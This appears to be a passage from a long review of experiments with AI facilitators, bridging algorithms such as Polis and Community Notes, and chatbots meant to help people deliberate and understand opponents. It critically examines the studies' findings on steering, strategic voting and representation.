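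The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models under the simplest prompt. The second, with 675, compared having no facilitator with having the summarizing one or another that looked for problems such as hasty agreement or one person dominating. Each group went through all three conditions in random order. These are the second study's average scores for how similar the members' splits were, where 100 means identical:

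| Condition | Before the chat | After the chat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summarizing facilitator | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Problem-spotting facilitator | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference to the gain, but the experiment left little room for one. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the real donations, so every group had a reason to agree. Even without a facilitator, at least half of the discussions ended with all three members choosing the same split. People divided by a real conflict of interest might have needed more help.

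The five-minute limit also made the facilitators' job harder, because reading their messages took up some of the participants' time. In one chat from the first study, GPT-5 mini opened by suggesting three splits. It then kept averaging people's proposals and asking everyone to accept the result. When a participant wrote that humanitarian aid mattered more than the rainforest, it replied with a new average and didn't mention that reason. Time ran out before the group agreed. This is one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The facilitators were also small, fast models from 2025, so a current model with half an hour might do much better.

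### Steering without more agreement

The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them.

One transcript shows how this could happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear began with 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator preferred to split the money equally between the animal charities and give the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. The facilitator repeated Alligator's split, Bear moved towards it, and the facilitator put it to the group as a proposal. About a minute and a half after Alligator first mentioned that split,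 the facilitator announced a unanimous decision. The facilitator had twice invited the group to consider giving something to the orphans, though, and these three might have reached the same result alone.

The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and comparing nine charities under two facilitators meant 18 comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. But the drop for the Global Fund for Women was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

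It is less certain that all of the drop was steering, meaning a shift caused by the tool rather than by participants' own reasons. The problem-spotting facilitator often asked people to explain their choices, which might have brought out more doubts like those of a participant in a chat without a facilitator, who found the women's charity "too vague". A drop caused by such doubts would be a result of discussion. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the drop was larger in groups where the facilitator had repeated a low figure.

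Steering can also build up when a tool rewrites the messages people send each other, because people pass on their shifted views and the tool shifts them again. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a bias in such a tool affects where a group's opinions settle. In a simple model of this kind, each person's view becomes a weighted average of their own starting view and the messages they receive. Suppose the tool shifts every message by two points in the same direction on a 100-point scale. If people give the messages half the weight, the group's average view settles two points from where it otherwise would have. If they give the messages 80% of the weight, it settles eight points away.

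### What does participants' approval show?

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, even though it hadn't significantly increased agreement. Many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, a reason given by 90 of the people who preferred the summarizing facilitator and 106 of those who preferred the problem-spotting one.

The chats themselves were no more equal with a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each group member sent. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing one and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one. These differences are small and have no consistent direction. Groups with a facilitator also sent slightly fewer messages of their own, 14 per chat instead of 15.

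The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence that people felt more included is mixed. After each round, participants rated how heard and understood they had felt on a five-point scale. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. The comments about inclusivity came only from people explaining why they preferred a facilitator. Message counts are also an incomplete measure of inclusion. If the facilitator repeated a quiet member's one point to the group, that member may have had more influence without sending more messages.

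Choosing a tool by user approval can favor the wrong features. In the first study, participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku 4.5. The two preferred models wrote well over 500 words per five-minute chat, about five times as many as the three participants combined, while Haiku wrote 226. Participants in Haiku's groups wrote slightly more and gained at least as much agreement. This comparison covers only three models, which also differed in other ways, but a company that kept whichever version users liked best could end up with a facilitator that talks too much.

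Participants' approval is still good evidence about things they can observe. For example, the most common request from users of the summarizing facilitator was that it interrupt less. Steering is harder for participants to notice because each group sees only its own conversation. Nobody in a group of three can tell that groups with a facilitator give a charity 5.5 points less on average. The Habermas Machine's users rarely felt unwanted pressure, but that doesn't rule out a shift of this kind. Detecting such a shift requires comparable groups that discuss the same question without the tool.

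### Can people gain by misstating their views?

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people give their opinions sincerely. Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, gives reason to doubt that they always will. The best-known result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which covers voting rules that pick a single winner and under which any of three or more options can win. Unless one voter always decides the result, someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) builds on social choice theory to test whether language models can find lies that benefit them in elections.

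Voters can also gain by lying under the Schulze method, the machine's counting rule. In the nine-person election described earlier, four people ranked the statements X, Y, Z, three ranked them Z, X, Y, and two ranked them Y, Z, X. Statement X won, which was the worst result for the last two. If those two had instead ranked the statements Z, Y, X, their second choice, Z, would have beaten both X and Y by 5 to 4 and won.

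To do this, they would need to know roughly how the others would vote. The Habermas Machine makes that difficult, because members write in private and a reward model predicts their rankings of most drafts. But people who use it repeatedly could learn what works. Tessler and colleagues note that the effects are hard to predict in such a complex system.

Averages are easier to manipulate than medians. Suppose Ana wants 60% of a budget to go to road safety, while Ben and Carla each want 30%. If all three are honest, the average is 40%. If Ana claims to want 100%, the average rises to about 53%, much closer to what she really wants. The median, or middle value, would stay at 30% however much she exaggerated. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) concludes that groups should avoid averaging when people care about the result and can misrepresent their views.

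In the charity experiments, a group's allocation was the average of its members' final splits, so members could have gained by exaggerating. The reward for agreement discouraged this, because an extreme split would have reduced the group's influence on the donations. But it also gave people a reason to hide disagreement. A participant who still thought the orphans deserved 20% could protect the group's influence by entering the same split as the others, and the researchers would then count that concession as agreement.

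When a mediator reads free text, people can also word their contributions to sway the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes experiments in which strategically worded contributions distorted group statements written by language models, and defences that substantially reduced the problem. Tessler and colleagues call for more research and for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Before relying on a mediator, a council could ask a few volunteers to try to get their way using any wording they liked, then compare the resulting group statement with the one produced when everyone wrote honestly.

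## Does it help to reward agreement across opposing groups?

If a tool only counts approvals, content can score well with the support of one large faction. Bridging is meant to prevent this by favouring content that is popular across groups that usually disagree. It has been used far more than any AI mediator, mainly through Polis and through Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections on X (formerly Twitter).

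### Two ways to score a statement

Suppose 1,000 residents vote on two statements about traffic. One opinion group has 800 members and the other has 200.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the group of 800 | 90% | 65% |
| Approval in the group of 200 | 30% | 60% |
| Total approval | 78% | 64% |
| Lower of the two rates | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two rates | 0.27 | 0.39 |

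Statement X wins an ordinary count by 780 approvals to 640. Statement Y wins on both bridging scores, because neither group dislikes it much.

The simpler score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each a is the share of one group that agrees with the statement. The formula applies the Rawlsian rule to groups instead of individuals. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used it as a proxy for consensus, to pick the public responses from which GPT-4 drafted policy clauses.

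Polis multiplies the groups' rates instead. The nonprofit that runs it gives the formula in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*:

score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 are the same small adjustment for new statements that Polis's priority formula uses, and they hardly matter once a statement has hundreds of votes.

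The product and the minimum can rank statements differently. A statement with 100% approval in one group and 50% in the other has a higher product than Y (0.50 versus 0.39) but a lower minimum (0.50 versus 0.60). Under the product, high approval in one group can make up for low approval in the other. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. Approval of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so products from consultations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

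Neither score accounts for group size, so a group of 20 would count as much as the group of 800. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, because a single small group united against a statement can keep its score low, which guards against "tyranny of the majority". Ignoring size also gives a near-veto to any set of people that the software identifies as a group. Suppose the software split the 200 into two groups of 100, and Y had 90% approval in one and 30% in the other. Y's lowest rate would fall to 0.30, no better than X's, although nobody had changed a vote.

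### How Polis finds its groups

Polis works out the groups from the votes, without asking people which side they are on:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement.
2. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
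3. It places a number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. It does this for different numbers of groups, from two up to five, and chooses the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

Each step involves a debatable choice. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people can end up far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* calls the grouping method "very old and simple" but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret. The blanks also matter, because most of the table typically starts out empty. In Gelauff's collection of 119 Polis consultations, the typical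 one had 128 statements but only about 32 votes per participant.

Polis reported two groups in three quarters of those consultations. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 cases, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from the previous one, so its result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't treat the recalculated numbers as more correct. But if the same votes can produce two groups or four, they can also produce different bridging scores. Gelauff advises organizers to do their own analysis afterwards, and it would be sensible to check whether the winning statement still wins with three or four groups.

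The procedure also always splits participants into at least two groups, even when they broadly agree. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) identifies an open problem in distinguishing a deep political divide from a harmless one, such as that between "librarians" and "people who like fishing". A statement that appeals to both of those groups may not bridge any important divide.

### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from viewpoint

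On Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system has no fixed groups. It places every rater and every note on a line and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is how generous this rater is, and i(note) is how helpful raters find this note whatever their viewpoint. The f values are the rater's and the note's positions on the line. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. A computer adjusts all these values until the predictions fit the real ratings, which count as 1, 0.5 or 0. It penalizes large i values five times as heavily as large f values, so the fitting uses viewpoint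 first to account for the ratings. In the basic version, the public sees a note if i(note) reaches 0.40.

For example, let μ be 0.3, and suppose all raters are equally generous (an i of 0) and stand at either +1 or −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness apart from viewpoint, i | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Viewpoint, f | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at +1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Predicted rating from a rater at −1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
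| Average if 90% of raters are at +1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Note A has the higher average rating because most raters share its viewpoint. But only note B passes the threshold, because the formula attributes much of A's support to that shared viewpoint.

### Did the rule make raters less partisan?

Community Notes began with a majority rule and switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. It scored how cleanly contributors' ratings of each other divided them into two opposing camps, with a higher score meaning a cleaner split. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

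The rules for contributors may explain the extra negativity. New members earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than checking that its sources support it. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, because a score meant to identify good judges also rewards guessing what others will decide.

The comparison has no control group, and the platform was growing and changing at the same time. But the pattern held among contributors active in both periods, so newcomers can't fully account for it. Evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten outside evaluators gave notes from after the switch a higher average score, 28.8 versus 15.5, but with only 160 notes the difference could easily be due to chance.

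### Which notes does the public see?

The public sees very few notes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.3 million notes from the platform's June 2026 data, all with at least five ratings, and found that 10.85% were on display. They sorted about a fifth of the notes into topics by keyword:

| Topic | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
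| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

A note on a scam is about four times as likely to appear as one on immigration or Gaza, because people on both sides recognize a fake giveaway but rarely agree on which claims about immigration are misleading.

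A shortage of raters, as well as disagreement, can lower publication rates. Notes in Greek are published less often than average, at 7.8%, but they also get about half as many ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate. Many of the unpublished Greek notes had probably attracted too few raters rather than failed to persuade them.

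A single line may also be too simple to describe disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same formula with two lines and found that the second clearly improved its predictions of ratings not used to fit it, while a third added little. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, the platform published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. For example, a note about vaccines might win over raters on both the left and the right who trust health agencies, but not those on either side who don't. The one-line model would give this note a low score for appeal, even though it won support from both left and right.

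This doesn't mean such notes should appear. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be looser. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open, and the ratings alone aren't enough to decide it.

### Notes that disappear

Community Notes recalculates scores as new ratings arrive, so a published note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, tracked 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10% of them at some point, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by people with many followers.

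People rate a note differently once it is visible. In the hours after display, the number of ratings rose by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. These opponents gave only about 8% of the ratings in this period. Yet when Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without those ratings, estimated helpfulness rose more for the notes that later disappeared than for those that stayed up.

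Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating rather than poor quality. Their rerun shows that opponents' ratings mattered, but removing a note's critics would raise its score even if the critics were right. Better evidence for their conclusion is that opponents also became more negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. Chance probably plays a part too, because a score that is recalculated repeatedly will sometimes cross 0.40 by luck and then fall back, much as the best-scoring of 32 drafts tends to have a score that is too high.

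A small number of raters can determine whether a note is shown. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined 184 million ratings up to December 2025 and found that about 20% of raters had given 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also more politically polarized than the rest. When the researchers reran the platform's published code with different pools of raters, whether a note was shown often depended on a few dozen very active people. Bridging limits the power of a one-sided majority, but it makes it easier for a small, determined group to block a note, because the note needs some support from that group's side.

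### Has a silent system failed?

The low publication rates on elections or Gaza could mean that the system is working as intended. Its makers wanted to show only notes that people on both sides would accept, and many notes on divisive posts may be slanted or argue about opinions. But we can't tell from the publication rate alone whether the unpublished notes have these flaws or are accurate but unwelcome to one side.

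That requires checking the unpublished notes. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. If that figure is roughly right, the system often fails as a fact-checker on this topic. Whether a polling station closed early doesn't depend on how many people from each party believe it did. Notes that do appear are also slow. Bertani and colleagues cite research that found a note appears on average 26 hours after the post, when most of the reposting is over.

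The absence of a note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Similarly, readers who have seen notes on other posts may assume that a post without one has been checked and found accurate. But the note may be missing because no one wrote one, too few people rated it, or raters split along party lines.

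A consultation tool has an easier task because it can report a split as a finding. Polis shows organizers which statements divide the groups and which unite them. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for social networks. A network would label a post with the communities that accept it or are divided over it, and would pair bridging with "balancing", which gives each community a fair share of attention. Under this approach, Community Notes might tell readers that a note exists but that raters disagree about it. This wouldn't tell readers who is right, and some would treat the label as a reason to doubt an accurate note, but it would give them more information than showing nothing.

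Withholding divisive content is therefore reasonable when a tool has to produce a joint text and the groups can keep arguing elsewhere, but it is a poor way to decide what is true.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Notes about Israel and Gaza had the lowest publication rate in the table, yet participants in a bridging process agreed widely on the same conflict. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe dialogues they ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 people from peacebuilding organizations took part. The organizers treated them as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Using only two groups might have marginalized the Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify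 with either side.

Each group first held its own online dialogue, and about 120 people then joined a shared one. Every dialogue followed the same steps:

1. Participants anonymously answered open questions in their own language and voted on a sample of other people's answers. Software estimated the votes they hadn't cast.
2. The organizers picked out answers with broad support, using both the lowest approval rate in any group and the Community Notes formula.
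3. A language model condensed these answers into short statements, keeping the participants' wording where it could. Native speakers and representatives of the sides reviewed the result.
4. Participants voted on the final statements. This step involved no AI, so anyone could check the count.

The organizers used two bridging scores because the minimum can eliminate a statement that unites Israelis and Palestinians. This can happen when the minimum covers many small groups, such as age bands or levels of religious observance, and the estimate for one of them is low.

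The separate dialogues came first, to build trust. Each group listed "red lines", which were things its own members would not do or would not accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza named calls for forced displacement as unacceptable, and Israeli Jews had independently said that they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people worried that this would rule out any discussion of why the attack had happened. The two sides' facilitators agreed that calling the attack morally right crossed the line but explaining its causes did not. That gave both sides a way to discuss a subject they disagreed on, which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer mean by meta-consensus.

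The shared dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% agreement in every group. The most popular, with at least 96%, was a call to recognize both peoples' right to self-determination. The least popular was a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

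Those are high figures for people on opposite sides of a war, and the organizers say many had doubted whether a joint dialogue was possible. But the participants had chosen to work for peace, so the figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the bridging scores added beyond what a skilled human drafter would have achieved.

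Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones, so a tool that looks only for agreement may drift towards harmless statements. Dong and colleagues found no stable link between ambiguity and cross-group support on Polis, but a statement can be clear and still require little of anyone, as with the demand to recognize both sides' trauma. A demand that set a border would be harder to agree on but more useful in a negotiation. Konya and colleagues suggest scoring statements for concreteness as well as bridging.

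### Giving each group its own statement

A tool can also produce several statements instead of seeking one text that everybody accepts. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues use a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population proportionally. The statements may contradict each other. In a slate of five for 100 people, each statement represents 20 of them.

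Under their guarantee, called balanced justified representation, each person is assigned to one statement on the slate, with equal numbers for each. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 6, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 5 or higher. The same rule applies at every other rating level, and the possible statements include any that someone could write, not only those that participants submitted.

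A simple procedure achieves this:

1. Find the statement that 20 people like best, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
2. Put it on the slate and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until the slate is full.

This works because whenever 20 people all rate some statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at 5 or higher. Just before the procedure first sets aside any of the 20, all of them are still available, so it could choose the statement they all liked. It always picks the statement whose twentieth-highest rating among the remaining people is greatest, so everyone it sets aside in that round, including at least one of the 20, must rate the chosen statement at 5 or higher.

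The proof assumes that the language model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and predict perfectly how each person would rate it. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia later showed in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) that a version of the guarantee still holds when the model makes such errors, though it weakens gradually as they grow.

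Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents, produced five statements, and asked a new sample of 100 to rate them. They matched the new participants to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one said it captured their view less than "well". In a randomized trial that Gelauff cites, people also felt better represented by a summary from a related social choice method than by one from Polis.

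In the town of 1,000, a proportional slate of five gives one statement to every 200 people. The smaller opinion group, with 200 members, is just large enough to claim one if its members want the same thing. It can't block the other four. Bridging would have let it do so, which might have given it too much power. On a slate of four, each statement needs 250 people, so the guarantee no longer protects the group, and it may get no statement at all.

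Giving each view equal space can also mislead. If nine people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a slate with one short statement for each view suggests an even split. The 2025 version therefore limits the total number of words and divides them proportionally, so the nine would get nine tenths of the space.

The guarantee ensures only that at least one of the 20 like-minded people gets a statement as good as the one they all wanted. The other 19 may get a worse one. A slate also leaves the decision to somebody else. With a slate of two for the four neighbours, the procedure would probably choose "close the street" for Ana and Dev, and then whatever Ben and Carla could both accept, perhaps "keep the street open to residents and deliveries". The council would learn what each pair wanted. But even if all four would have signed the Sunday plan, it might never appear, because only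 Carla likes it best.

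## Can a tool help people understand opponents without moving them to agree?

The council can learn what each group wants by reading a slate of statements, but Ana and Ben learn little about each other's reasons. Li and colleagues tested a reflection chatbot meant to help people recognize opposing reasons without requiring them to accept any.

### Seven minutes of questions

The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral briefing on one of three policies and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, and requiring some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to work, study or volunteer to keep their coverage.

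Some participants then spent seven minutes using the chatbot to examine their own view and an opponent's. Others wrote answers to a list of similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, each group discussed the policy by text chat for ten minutes, without AI.

Unlike a list of questions, the chatbot could respond to what people told it. It could ask how a policy would work in practice or raise one competing consideration, but it was instructed not to raise a string of objections, which might make people defensive. One supporter of the Medicaid rule said that people who want public help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how that fitted with the participant's earlier remark that health comes before wealth. The participant noticed that the rule was circular, since people need to be healthy to work but would have to work to keep their health cover.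 In the group chat, the participant still defended the principle but warned that the rule might hurt people who were too ill to work.

Discussions held after people used the chatbot scored higher on the DQI, the coding scheme for justification and respect. Messages scored an average of 0.23 points higher than those in the video groups (d = 0.31) and 0.19 points higher than those in the writing groups (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference.

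Respect for counterarguments accounted for about a third of the gain over the video groups, fuller justifications for a quarter, and attempts to find common ground for a fifth, although none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The chatbot never asked for agreement, but part of the gain came from users seeking it, which raises scores on the index. Chatbot users also looked up outside information more often, which may have helped them give better reasons.

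The benefit appeared mainly in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38). In the 88 like-minded groups, it was close to zero (d = 0.04). This is plausible, because preparing for an opponent is of little use when everyone agrees. But the estimate for like-minded groups is too imprecise to rule out an equally large benefit. Also, roughly three quarters of those groups discussed broadcasting, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

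Before the discussion, chatbot users rated their understanding of opponents' reasons about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale than people in either comparison condition (d = 0.16 and 0.17). They also reported more empathy for opponents than the writers did (d = 0.15), but not clearly more than the video watchers did.

After the discussion, most of these differences were no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the conditions had largely evened out, perhaps because talking to real opponents gave everyone what the chatbot had given some people beforehand. The averages only loosely support this. Chatbot users' lead over video watchers fell from 0.24 to 0.21 points in understanding but grew from 0.12 to 0.24 in empathy. The estimates became less certain but not clearly smaller, so the advantage may have lasted.

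### Did the questions bring opinions together?

The opinion data matter here because the chatbot wasn't supposed to move anyone's opinion.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
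| Narrowing of the gap within groups during the discussion (points) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Overall, people changed their minds about equally in all three conditions, and the direction of change didn't differ. On average, participants moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid rule, and hardly moved on broadcasting. The chatbot seems to have made some changes happen earlier, since its users moved more before the discussion and less during it. These results are evidence that the chatbot didn't steer its users, though only on these three policies.

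Yet the gap between the two most distant members of a group narrowed most after the chatbot. Both results can be true because how far people move doesn't determine whether they move closer together. If Ana goes from 6 to 5 and Ben from 2 to 3, the gap between them falls from 4 to 2. If Ana instead goes from 6 to 7, they have both moved just as far, but the gap is still 4.

If this finding holds, a tool can bring opinions closer together even when it isn't designed to, so designers can't assume that a neutral prompt will keep a tool from affecting agreement. But the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues report that the gap narrowed in each condition, but not whether it narrowed significantly more in one than in another. The p-value for the video groups implies a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way, so a difference of 0.19 points between conditions could easily be due to chance. The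 gap also narrowed two thirds as much without any chatbot.

Another problem is that the researchers measured the narrowing from after the reflection stage. Suppose a group starts at 6, 4 and 2, and reflection moves the first person to 7. If the discussion then brings the group to 5, 4 and 3, the gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 5 to 2, a narrowing of 3. A group that watched the video and went straight from 6, 4 and 2 to 5, 4 and 3 would show a narrowing of only 2, although both groups began and ended in the same place. Comparing the first survey with the last would remove this problem.

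The size of the gap also can't show why it shrank. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes two kinds of convergence that can produce the same final spread of opinions. In one, everybody shifts towards the average by the same proportion, so the most supportive person is still the most supportive. In the other, people reconsider, and some sceptics become supporters while some supporters become sceptics. The chatbot may have encouraged some reconsideration. Before the discussion, 13.8% of its users switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of the writers and 6.4% of the video watchers.

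One of the transcripts that Li and colleagues chose as illustrations shows something close to understanding without agreement. A chatbot user rated facial recognition 1 out of 7 at every stage. In the group chat, this person argued against it, citing privacy and consent, but granted that it could help police catch criminals and find missing people. Their messages averaged 7.40 on the DQI. A writer who also began and ended at 1 mostly told stories of police abuse and averaged 3.80.

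Other tools do seem to change people's opinions, even when they ask questions instead of making claims. The open-source consultation platform deliberation.io includes a "Socratic dialogue", in which a language model asks people about their views. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) report in *DELIBERATION.IO* that this dialogue substantially affected both people's stated positions and how thoughtful their arguments were.

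### Rewording messages during an argument

An earlier approach was to improve people's messages while they argued. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 to chat online about US gun regulation and paired each with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

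The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message every other turn. It offered three rewordings: one that restated the partner's point, one that acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one that only made the message more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit one, or keep the original. Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

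Argyle and colleagues found that people whose partner had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Both people in the pair became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views, but neither changed position on guns. This willingness is close to Gutmann and Thompson's idea of reciprocity. Only 44% of participants were in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions, so the researchers also compared chats of equal length with and without the assistant.

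The experiment is good evidence that a tool can make a dispute feel better without settling it. But if Ben feels understood because a language model restated his point, he has learned little about Ana. She may have clicked on the suggestion without taking it in, and the experiment would still have recorded an improvement.

Rewording can also change what a message means. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewritten messages covered the same topics as the originals, but two messages on the same topic can make opposite claims. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) includes a reply that accuses Democrats of hating America and wanting retribution. In the model's reworded version, the writer agrees that both Democrats and Republicans love the country. A reader would form a friendlier but false impression of the writer.

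Letting people edit the suggestions is a weak safeguard. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), language models wrote opinion paragraphs for 1,501 British adults from their own ratings, notes or drafts. The researchers asked people to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor.

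Later work suggests that an assistant could improve more than tone. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) used a language model to vary the political messages that people replied to. Better reasons, a better tone and a willingness to compromise together made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other viewpoints, but again did not change their political attitudes. An assistant could therefore help Ben understand what Ana thinks by asking her for a reason instead of supplying a compliment.

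The order in which people meet opposing views may matter too. In a pilot study that Pei and colleagues describe, people felt more respect and felt better represented when a page of comments began with views like their own and gradually moved to different ones, compared with a random order.

### Showing people what opponents want

People can also be wrong about what their opponents want. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that supporters of a political party tend to overestimate how extreme the other side is. This can lead to what Braley and colleagues (2023) called a "subversion dilemma," in which people who value democracy abandon its rules because they expect their opponents to do so first.

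A simple chart of people's views may help. Suppose Ana thinks nearly everyone who wants the street open would reject any closure, when 60% of them would accept one on Sundays. Seeing the real distribution would correct her belief without giving her any argument about the street.

Braley and colleagues tested a chart of this kind in 2025. They asked participants whether the military should be used against peaceful protesters, and showed some of them how others had answered. According to a summary by Pei and colleagues, support for protecting peaceful protest then rose across party lines, and people became more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives.

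Enríquez and colleagues describe this mechanism as informational rather than persuasive, because people correct a mistaken belief about others. However, participants' opinions on the issue also became more alike, so the result is not an example of understanding without agreement. Some participants may have become less afraid of their opponents, while others may have joined what looked like the majority.

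Showing people what others think can change their own views. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), a chart of overall public opinion on gun policy made moderates more supportive of the policies that were popular nationally. A chart that split opinion by party made moderate conservatives more supportive of their own party's policies. A designer who chooses between two accurate charts may therefore influence which group's views people move toward.

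The correction may also be fragile. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) cites a finding that such corrections stopped working once people read about the uncertainty of survey methods or about competing surveys. The residents who log in to a consultation often differ from those who don't, and the tool should disclose this even if the chart then has less effect.

### Discovering agreement and generating it

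Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already expressed from AI that generates consensus statements. Bridging scores belong mainly to the first kind, and the Habermas Machine to the second.

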